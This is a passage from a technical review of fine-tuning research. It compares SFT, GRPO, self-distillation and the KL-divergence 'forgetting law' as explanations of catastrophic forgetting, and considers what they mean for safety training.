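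On average, the prompt no longer changes the weights. GRPO updates stop even more abruptly, because the advantages are zero when all the answers in a group are equally good. The gradient from stale data is generally not zero at this point. It reaches zero only when the model produces the stored answers in the same proportions as the data, which amounts to memorizing up to five specific texts per prompt. Self-SFT therefore keeps changing the weights after the model has learned the task, and the model uses those same weights for every other prompt. The algebra does not show how much of the measured forgetting comes from this extra training.

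### Resampling during training

If staleness is the problem, periodically replacing the stored answers should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with Iterative-SFT. At the start of each epoch (a pass over the prompts), the current model writes a new set of answers, the checking program discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. The method does not penalize wrong answers, and it samples once per epoch, whereas GRPO samples at every step.

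The study tested sampling once per epoch on the two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU, running as many rounds as it took to match the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers. The method reached comparable or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting. This may be the study's most useful result for safety training, because the method is much easier to organize than full reinforcement learning.

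However, the test left out Llama, which forgot far more than Qwen when trained on IFEval or MMLU, and Countdown, which caused Qwen's largest losses. Resampling also differs from Self-SFT in two ways: the answers come from a newer model, and the texts are new each time instead of repeated. Drawing a new set of answers from the unchanged base model at every epoch would separate the two effects.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run, then used them for SFT. These data are offline, yet the model trained on them gained almost as much as the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. The answers come from successive versions of the model, from the base model to one that has learned the task. Training on a fixed data set can therefore preserve old abilities if the data stay close to the answers the model would give as it learns. Recording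 the answers requires a reinforcement learning run, so the method saves nothing the first time, but developers could reuse the data.

### Offline data that reduced forgetting

Two earlier studies reported much more protection from self-written data than Self-SFT gave. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave a model each question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own version of the answer. Where they could check the result, as in mathematics, they went back to the reference answer whenever the model's final answer didn't match it. They then ran ordinary SFT on the rewritten set. Most of their experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

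Training on the reference answers of OpenFunctions, a tool-use data set, raised the model's score on that task from 19.6 to 34.8 percent but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 29.4 to 21.5 percent. Training on the rewritten answers raised the tool-use score to 36.6 percent and left the mathematics score at 29.1 percent. The model forgot less as the share of rewritten answers in the mix increased.

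The results for safety are less reassuring. The base model resisted 88.9 percent of harmful requests that carried a jailbreak, a string of text designed to defeat its refusals. After training on GSM8K, this fell to 54.8 percent with the reference answers and 65.6 percent with the rewritten ones. Rewriting prevented about 11 points of the 34-point drop, so the model still became much easier to jailbreak, even when trained only on school mathematics with answers it had rewritten itself.

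Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, asked which property of self-written data gives the protection. Their candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave that token, so a text has a perplexity of 1 if the model was certain of every token. For Llama 3 8B, the human-written solutions to the MBPP programming problems had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for the model's own solutions.

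They then kept the human-written solutions and left out of the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, that is, every token to which the base model gave a probability below 0.4. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, trained on MBPP or on MATH, as percentage changes relative to the base model's scores:

| Training answers | MBPP: trained task | MBPP: other tasks | MATH: trained task | MATH: other tasks |
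|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | −2.2 | −34.7 | −17.8 | −14.1 |
| Human-written, improbable tokens left out | 3.2 | −0.2 | 6.4 | −0.3 |
| Rewritten by the model | −9.6 | −5.3 | 4.8 | −1.1 |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.6 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 0.3 |

Training on human-written text with the improbable tokens left out protected the model about as well as training on answers it wrote itself. This suggests that the protection depends on how probable the training text is under the base model, rather than on who wrote it.

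However, human-written answers made the model worse even at the task they were meant to teach, so the training settings were poorly suited to those data. When Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate to 1/200 of its usual value, training on the human-written MBPP solutions improved performance on that task by 1.3 percent and reduced it on other tasks by only 1.6 percent. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, leaving out a random quarter of the tokens reduced the drop in performance on other tasks from 38.2 to 8.6 percent. Leaving out the least probable quarter instead improved performance on those tasks by 0.4 percent. Perplexity therefore does matter, but much of the original damage disappeared under almost any milder form of training.

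Most of the conflict with Chen and colleagues arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yang's and Wu's teams found that self-written answers did less harm than human-written ones, while Chen's team found that they did more harm than GRPO, and both findings can be true. The amount learned also differs. In Wu's experiments, the models' own answers raised scores by less than 10 percent of their starting values, and a model that barely changes can't forget much. Yang's and Wu's teams also mostly used LoRA, which Wu's team chose because earlier work had found that it limits forgetting. When Yang's team tested jailbreaks, they too found a large loss that self-written data did not prevent.

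### A teacher that scores the student's own words

Iterative-SFT and GRPO both need a program that can recognize a correct answer. On-policy distillation replaces it with a second model, called the teacher. The model in training, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's $q$ at each point of the student's text:

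$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

In policy-gradient terms, each token gets its own advantage, $\log (q/\pi_\theta)$. If the student assigned a probability of 0.5 to a word it wrote and the teacher assigns it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61 and the word becomes less likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59 and the word becomes more likely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

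*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines self-distillation as distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. The last option is the most popular. The teacher may receive a worked solution or, in the SDPO method described in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), feedback such as error messages. The student receives only the question.

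In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used the same model as teacher and student, but gave only the teacher an expert's answer to each question. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42 percent of a set of tool-use problems unaided and all of them with the expert's answer in its prompt, so the student could learn from the teacher. Training the student on its own outputs improved it at science, tool use and medical questions without significant loss on six general benchmarks, whereas SFT on the same expert answers caused substantial losses. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones. The method took about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-parameter model, which made poor use of the expert's answers, learned less from it than from SFT.

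Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students offline on teacher-written texts. These students learned tool use less well than the on-policy student, but the comparison did not measure retention. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, measured both new-task performance and retention. In training on programming problems, SFT on the initial teacher's answers led to a lower score on the new task and more forgetting than on-policy training with SDPO. As in the Self-SFT results, stale answers from the same model protected it from forgetting less than fresh ones did.

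Fresh answers are not enough, however, if the teacher pulls in a harmful direction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained pretrained Qwen models on mathematics with SFT and with GRPO. They then used each trained model as the teacher of a new student that started from the same pretrained model. All the students trained on their own outputs. On seven tests outside mathematics, accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

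| Pretrained model | SFT | Student of the SFT model | GRPO | Student of the GRPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.95 | −0.21 | +1.03 | +1.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −4.50 | −2.72 | +0.23 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | −2.88 | −2.15 | +0.66 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

Students with SFT-trained teachers forgot, and the Qwen3 8B student forgot more than its teacher. That student gained 13.0 points in mathematics, close to the 14.2 points gained by the student with the GRPO-trained teacher, so the comparison is fair. Training on their own outputs therefore did not prevent students from forgetting when their teachers had learned their preferences from text they had not generated themselves.

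A stronger teacher did not help either. Qwen3 8B scored 51.4 percent on the tests outside mathematics, and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 35.2. After learning from the larger model, the smaller one scored 33.4. Xu and colleagues suspected that the student was picking up the larger model's general habits along with its mathematics. To separate the two, they built an artificial teacher from the student's own starting probabilities $p_0$ and applied to them only the change that mathematical training had made to the larger model:

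$$q_{\text{inc}}(v \mid s) \propto p_0(v \mid s)\,\frac{q_{\text{trained}}(v \mid s)}{q_{\text{pretrained}}(v \mid s)},$$

where $v$ is the next token and $s$ the text so far. With Qwen3 8B, trained by SFT, as the teacher of Qwen3 4B, this cut the student's loss outside mathematics from 1.9 points to 0.9. The remaining loss came with the changes that SFT had made.

The losses in this study are much smaller than those Chen and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that Xu's team started from models without chat or safety training, so the models lacked the abilities that fine-tuning damages most easily, and the team did not test safety.

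### Disagreements about self-distillation

The study that introduced SDPO found that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Denser ≠ Better*, where they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4 percent in mathematics and GRPO scored 44.7. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4, barely above the base model's 32.7, and its tool-use score was 9.9, compared with the base model's 48.9. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

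Those SDPO figures come from runs with a frozen teacher. Many self-distillation methods instead update the teacher after each step, moving its weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student's. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the model's performance collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which the teacher picks up the student's quirks and then reinforces them at every token. In training on mathematics alone, they replaced the continuous updates with a 40 percent update every ten steps, which moves the teacher about as far overall. Holding the teacher fixed between updates raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 34.4 to 55.0 percent.

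In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) systematically varied these choices across 1,200 training runs on two models. They changed whether the student or a teacher given the solution generated the outputs, how quickly they updated the teacher, and the direction of the KL divergence. Two of their five tasks contradicted what the models had already learned, for example by requiring arithmetic in base nine.

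On the contradictory tasks, the student learned much more from the teacher's outputs than from its own, with almost no change in retention. This counts against the view that only the student's own samples protect it from forgetting. It may also matter for safety training, which also requires a model to go against its habits. A student can learn little from its own samples if none of them resembles the desired behaviour.

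But the design limited how far retention could vary. For each model, Zuin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which no run lost more than five points on the general benchmarks, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal settings that cause heavy forgetting at higher rates. The teacher-written outputs also came from a model closely related to the student, and the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token. If the teacher gives one word 60 percent and another 40, the student is trained towards that split, while SFT on a single stored answer trains it towards 100 percent for whichever word that answer contains. Learning from the teacher's probabilities may therefore protect the student from forgetting even when it did not write the text.

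### Rare outputs and model collapse

Training on self-generated data can also make the model's outputs less varied. Some variety is lost before training starts, when the developer samples and filters the outputs. Suppose that a model answers one prompt correctly 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. With five tries each, as in Self-SFT, the first prompt contributes 4.5 correct answers on average and the second 0.5. The second has a 59 percent chance ($0.9^5$) of contributing none. The stored data thus consist largely of things the model could already do. With 32 tries, the number Wu and colleagues gave as an example, the chance of getting no correct answers to the second prompt falls to about 3 percent.

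Unusual correct answers disappear in the same way. If 2 percent of a model's answers to a prompt use an uncommon method, five samples will include that method only about 10 percent of the time. When none of them does, SFT raises the probability of the common methods and lowers that of the uncommon one.

Sampling settings can add to this. Developers often draw outputs at a temperature $T$ below 1, which favours the likelier tokens by replacing each token probability $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/T} / \sum_j p_j^{1/T}$. At $T = 0.7$, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent for two words become 95.8 and 4.2 percent. If a model learns those proportions exactly and then generates data for another round at the same temperature, the rarer word falls to 1.1 percent, and after a third round to under 0.2 percent.

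After many such rounds, in which each model trains on its predecessor's outputs, rare outputs vanish and errors build up. Researchers call this model collapse. This happens even at a temperature of 1. An output with a probability of 1 percent has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and models that reproduce their samples exactly can never recover it. Adding original data in every generation prevents total loss. If a tenth of each training set comes from the original source, the expected share of that output cannot fall below 0.1 percent.

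Model collapse and catastrophic forgetting have different causes. Forgetting can follow a single round of training on human-written text and affects abilities outside the training data, whereas collapse requires repeated rounds of training and affects the kind of output that the data contain. A model that fails safety tests after one round of Self-SFT has therefore undergone forgetting rather than collapse.

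Iterative-SFT and GRPO repeat the cycle of sampling and training, GRPO hundreds of times or more. The information that enters from outside in each round sets them apart. A program that checks answers removes errors before they can accumulate, but it does not preserve variety. Two correct solutions get the same reward, and if chance favours one early on, later samples will contain more of it.

Evidence on the variety of outputs is limited. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer each of 100 mathematics questions four times and measured how much the wording of the four answers overlapped. The overlap score rose from 20 for the base model to about 40 after training on programming problems, whether the training used ordinary human-written data or left out the improbable tokens. So fine-tuning narrowed the outputs even when people had written the examples. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for narrowing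 by giving models up to 128 attempts at each problem. The self-distilled model kept its lead over the base model throughout, whereas a model that had merely become more certain of answers it could already find would have lost its lead as the attempts increased.

In safety training, the filter itself can remove harmless variety. Suppose a developer generates pictures, discards any that a nudity detector flags, and trains on the rest. If the detector wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless beach scenes and 1 percent of street scenes, beaches become rarer in the training data, and the remaining beach pictures will show more coats and fewer swimsuits. A reward based on the same detector would push an online method in the same direction, and fresh samples would not correct this.

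## Distance from the original model as the explanation

Training on fresh samples reduced forgetting in many of these experiments, but the results do not show why. In *RL's Razor* (ICLR 2026), Shenfeld and colleagues propose that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its base. They argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting because, among the many ways to do well at a new task, it tends to find one close to the base model. If this is right, offline training should preserve abilities just as well when its data produce a model equally close to the base.

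They measure the distance as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the distribution of prompts in the new task, $\pi_0$ the base model and $\pi$ the trained one. They call the link between this number and the loss of old abilities an empirical forgetting law. Using the new task's prompts is convenient, because the developer already has them, whereas nobody can list everything a large model could do before.

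### Experiments without a KL penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, science (chemistry questions) or tool use. They ran GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why the GRPO-trained models stayed close to their base. For SFT, they used the same prompts with correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

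As GRPO raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas SFT lowered them. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on the benchmarks, while in chemistry and tool use the losses grew fastest as the model approached its highest accuracy. Chemistry SFT produced the same trade-off in larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

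The robot experiment used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model learned to pick up a can in a simulator, and was tested for forgetting on opening and closing drawers. SFT trained it to copy successful attempts by another robot model, RT-1, while reinforcement learning used OpenVLA's own attempts and a signal of success. At the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning again preserved more of the old skill.

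Training large models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The task has several good answers, as a request for a story or a picture does. The researchers first trained the network on 500 digits, each with a randomly chosen correct label, and on 500 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST data set. Then they trained it further on digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothes. They used different learning rates and checkpoints to get about 500 models per method.

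When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the models trained by reinforcement learning and those trained by SFT on two different labelings all fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). For the language models $R^2$ was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. Other measures of change did worse in ParityMNIST:

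| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Divergence from the original model predicted forgetting much better than weight change did. Divergence and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues, so they would correlate whatever the cause. But weight change also grows with training, so shared growth alone doesn't explain why divergence is the better predictor.

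### Offline labels that did better than reinforcement learning

A stronger test is to set the distance directly and measure whether forgetting changes with it. One SFT labeling for ParityMNIST labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Shenfeld and colleagues built a third, the oracle labeling, which keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the correct labels. For example, if the base model gave 8 a higher probability than 2 for an image of an even digit, the oracle labeling did too.

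SFT on the oracle labels retained more of the old task than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting in the experiment. In another ParityMNIST test, a network trained by reinforcement learning labeled the digits, and a second network was trained on those labels with SFT. The second network matched the first on both tasks, to within noise.

In these results, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, meaning which outputs it gave and in what proportions. This counts against the idea that offline data inherently cause forgetting. Even if SafeDiffusion-R1 did better than training on one offline data set, that would not show that offline training always causes forgetting.

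The toy task does favour the oracle labels, however. The base network had learned parity from random correct labels, so it probably spread its probability over the five correct digits, and training on the oracle labels largely preserves that spread. If the spread were perfectly even, switching to 0 for every even digit would move the network $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), choosing evenly between 0 and 4 would move it 0.92 nats, and the oracle labels would not move it at all. A safety developer usually needs to change the base model's behaviour, and so has no target this close to the base model.

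### Why on-policy training stays close

In the chemistry experiments, on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as offline ones while diverging much less from the original model, whether or not they penalized wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a lemma about the filtering step of rejection sampling.

Let $p$ be a distribution over a finite set of outputs, and let $S$ be the outputs with a reward of 1, all others having a reward of 0. The model must produce a good output at least occasionally, so $p(S) > 0$. Rejection sampling gives the distribution $p(y)/p(S)$ on $S$ and zero elsewhere, written $p(\cdot \mid S)$. For any distribution $q$ that produces only good outputs,

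$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the divergence before it is zero only when $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$. The smallest change that makes every output good is therefore to discard the bad outputs and keep the relative proportions of the good ones.

Take a prompt for which an image generator draws a nude with probability 0.6 and one of three safe pictures otherwise. The table compares two ways of making it safe:

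| Picture | Base model | Keep only safe pictures | Always the rarest safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothed figure | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Distant figure | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| KL(new‖base), nats | 0 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

The first change moves the model $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$ nats from the original. Training it to answer the prompt with an empty beach every time moves it $-\log 0.01 = 4.61$ nats. Both changes make the prompt completely safe, so the extra 3.69 nats come from the choice of safe picture and are avoidable.

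The Self-SFT results of Chen and colleagues are surprising given the lemma. The correct answers that a base model writes are samples from this nearest distribution, yet training on them caused heavy forgetting. Self-SFT had moved the models far from the original model. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on IFEval, the KL divergence was 52.4 after Self-SFT and 2.6 after GRPO. The likely reason is that Self-SFT makes a model memorize a few stored texts, which represent the nearest distribution poorly. ParityMNIST has only ten possible outputs, so a data set can represent the nearest distribution much better.

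A theorem extends the lemma to repeated rounds of training. Let $P^*$ be the distributions that always earn a reward of 1, and $\Pi$ the policies that the model can represent. Each round filters the current policy's outputs and then fits the model to what is left:

$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi).$$

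A policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1 moves the weights in the direction of this fit. Under the theorem's assumptions, the rounds converge to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

which is the policy closest to the base model among all those that always succeed.

The assumptions are demanding. The set of outputs must be finite, and the reward must be 0 or 1. $\Pi$ must be an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalizing term, and its policies must give every output nonzero probability. At least one policy in $\Pi$ must succeed every time. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not form an exponential family, so training may not reach the nearest policy.

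Two of the theorem's assumptions also contradict each other if taken literally. A policy that gives every output some probability will sometimes produce a bad one, so it cannot succeed every time unless the task has no bad outputs. The theorem can therefore describe, at best, a limit that training approaches.

Ordinary gradient steps also differ from complete fits. Suppose a model stores one adjustable score for each of the four pictures and gets the probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing the scores. The average policy-gradient step then raises the score of each safe picture in proportion to its current probability, so the clothed figure gains on the other two safe pictures. If many small steps raise the safe share from 40 to 99 percent, the generator draws the clothed figure about 95 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent if the safe pictures kept their original proportions.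 The divergence is 1.02 nats instead of the minimum of 0.86. The generator is still far closer to the original model than one that always draws an empty beach, but it has lost variety that it would have kept under the theorem.

### The order of the two models

The theorem is about minimizing KL(new‖base), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖new). The difference was small in ParityMNIST, where $R^2$ was 0.93 for KL(new‖base) and 0.96 for KL(base‖new). It can matter a great deal in safety training, because the developer wants the model to stop producing some outputs, and KL(base‖new) is infinite if the probability of those outputs falls to zero.

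The oracle labels have the same problem. Shenfeld and colleagues define them as the always-correct labels with the smallest KL(base‖labels). But if the base network ever gives a wrong digit nonzero probability, this divergence is infinite for every candidate.

Two papers from 2026, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the study of self-distillation by Wang and colleagues, split the divergence in a way that resolves this. Let $z$ be the share of good outputs from the base model and $\alpha$ the share from the trained model. A superscript $+$ marks a model's distribution over good outputs alone, and a superscript $-$ its distribution over bad ones. Then

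$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = z\log\frac{z}{\alpha} + (1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha} + z\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0^+ \,\|\, \pi^+) + (1-z)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0^- \,\|\, \pi^-).$$

The two logarithmic terms depend only on how often the outputs are good. The two divergences on the right depend on the proportions within each group, and both are zero if the trained model keeps the base model's proportions. The divergence in the opposite order splits in the same way, so for any success rate below 100 percent, the same policy is nearest in both orders. As the success rate approaches 100 percent, that policy approaches the one in the lemma.

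They do not agree on how far away it is. For the generator that starts out 40 percent safe, the nearest policies lie at these distances:

| Safe share after training | KL(new‖base), nats | KL(base‖new), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| 99.99% | 0.92 | 4.85 |
| 100% | 0.92 | infinite |

Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.99 percent changes fewer than one picture in a hundred, but it more than doubles the divergence that the forgetting law uses. If removing the last nudes does not cause much more forgetting, the law fails at the success rates that safety developers aim for. KL(new‖base) barely changes over this range and might predict forgetting better.

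Wang and colleagues use the split to explain why SDPO forgot more than GRPO in their experiments. The SDPO teacher changes the base model's relative probabilities among the good answers and among the bad ones, which adds avoidable divergence. But they assume the forgetting law, so their derivation does not independently support it. The split also shows a drawback of a KL penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that a penalty on the full divergence, in either direction, lowers the success rate of the best policy, so some unsafe outputs remain.

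### Prompts that almost never get a safe output

If only one in 1,000 of the base model's samples is safe, the nearest completely safe policy is $-\log 0.001 = 6.9$ nats away. That is further than fine-tuning on the empty-beach data set moved the generator in the example. For real pictures the distance is at least this large, because sorting outputs into safe and unsafe cannot increase a KL divergence. Both online and offline methods have to move the model at least this far to make the prompt completely safe.

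Picking the nearest safe outputs also brings a smaller relative benefit on prompts where the base model is rarely safe. Suppose a data set always shows the same safe picture, which makes up half of the base model's safe outputs. Matching this data set adds $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats to the minimum distance from the base model. This increases the distance by 76 percent if the base model is safe 40 percent of the time, but by only 10 percent if it is safe once in 1,000 samples.

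Reinforcement learning may also fail to get started. In a group of 64 samples, the size that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models, the chance of at least one safe output would be about 6 percent. With a reward of 0 or 1, groups with no safe output would give no training signal. A graded reward that ranks unsafe outputs by severity would help, but the lemma and the theorem do not cover such rewards.

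### Divergence on old and new prompts

In safety training, the new task consists largely of unsafe prompts, while the abilities to be preserved show up on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence should be measured there, and they derive a bound. If $\bar D$ is the average KL(old‖new) per token on an old task, over answers that the old model would write, then the average reward on that task changes by at most

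$$B\sqrt{\frac{H\bar D}{2}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The product $H\bar D$ is the divergence over a whole answer. At 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that when a model has fully learned an old task, the later rise in its cross-entropy loss on that task exactly equals the expected KL divergence between its old and new predictions on the task.

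Divergence on old prompts is therefore nearly the definition of forgetting. It is much less obvious that divergence on new prompts should predict forgetting, and Luo and colleagues argue that it can only if the new and old prompts are similar enough. In principle, a model could change all its answers to one kind of prompt and none of its answers to any other.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism, but offer some evidence that the changes spread beyond the new task. In ParityMNIST, the training steps that caused the largest divergence on digits also tended to move the weights in a direction that made the network worse at recognizing clothes. They also fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to language models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, and compared each model's internal representations with the base model's. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match,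 the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains forgetting without relying on such spreading. It treats old and new abilities as two components of a single distribution and proves that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old component to zero. This shows how SFT can move a model very far from the base model. But the analysis does not model separate prompts, so it does not explain why training on unsafe requests would damage the answers to harmless ones.

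Luo and colleagues also found that on-policy training can cause substantial forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. Its average score on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 percent to 53.1 percent with GRPO, 50.9 percent with the related method GSPO, and 44.9 percent with SFT. Their method, CPO, limits changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it raised the average to 64.3 percent. CPO also kept the divergence on old tasks much lower than GSPO did, which is consistent with their argument for measuring divergence on those tasks.

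### Tests of the law by other researchers

Chen and colleagues measured KL(base‖new) for their two smaller models, using 100 examples from the task each model had trained on. The table gives each divergence with the non-target drop, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Base model | Training task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 61.1 (26.2) | 52.4 (6.9) | 2.6 (1.6) |
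| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 48.4 (28.9) | 39.3 (34.6) | 4.1 (0.3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 1,254.7 (24.2) | 796.7 (25.3) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 47.8 (6.2) | 25.0 (3.0) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 9.2 (11.9) | 3.0 (14.0) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 846.6 (29.5) | 896.1 (19.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

In every row, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, as the law predicts. But the law does not explain the differences between the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six rows, the kind with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. The law fits comparisons across tasks even less well. Llama diverged by 70.6 nats with GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen diverged by 3.0 nats with Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points.

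Across all 18 models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. The Countdown divergences are much larger than the rest and may distort that figure. Taking logarithms of the divergences reduces their influence and raises the correlation to about 0.62, which is still moderate. The law might fit better within a single task, but then a developer could not use a divergence measured on one task to predict forgetting on another.

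Robot research has reproduced the difference in forgetting between the methods more clearly than the law linking forgetting to distance from the original model. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning forgot little, but replacing reinforcement learning with SFT caused severe forgetting. Removing any other main ingredient of the training recipe also caused severe forgetting, so on-policy training alone was not enough. The paper cites the correlation from *RL's Razor* to explain its result.

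*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks at how later fine-tuning affects a model's safety. It plots safety and helpfulness scores against the KL divergence from the model before fine-tuning, and most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token. Over a 300-token answer, that would allow a divergence of up to 90 nats, so per-token and per-answer figures can be compared only if the answer's length is known.

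Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned chat models on invented news stories or biomedical documents, using several variants of SFT. For two of the models, they compared per-token divergence on the training material with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, and three were negative. With only six data points each, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the results neither confirm nor refute the law.

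The same study added a KL penalty to SFT to try to prevent forgetting. After training on the news stories, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 23.9 percent on hard mathematics problems without the penalty and 36.2 percent with it, close to its original 37.2 percent. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 49.9 percent to 24.5 percent without the penalty and to 27.6 percent with it. The penalty did not protect abilities reliably, though it had the same strength for both models and may have been too weak for the larger one.

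Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the losses were largest in instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that had improved most when developers turned the pretrained models into chat models. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between that earlier improvement and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Two models at the same distance from their original models could therefore lose very different amounts, depending on how recently they had acquired the tested abilities.

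## Rival explanations of why on-policy training forgets less

Distance from the base model predicted forgetting well in a toy task but only moderately in language models, so other factors may also explain the on-policy advantage. Researchers have attributed it to the direction of the KL divergence, the use of wrong answers, the KL penalty, and small or sparse weight changes. Some also doubt that the advantage is as large as it looks, because SFT can forget much less with gentler training settings. The evidence comes from small simulations and from language models, some of which also take images as input. None of these experiments targeted safety.

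### Forward and reverse KL

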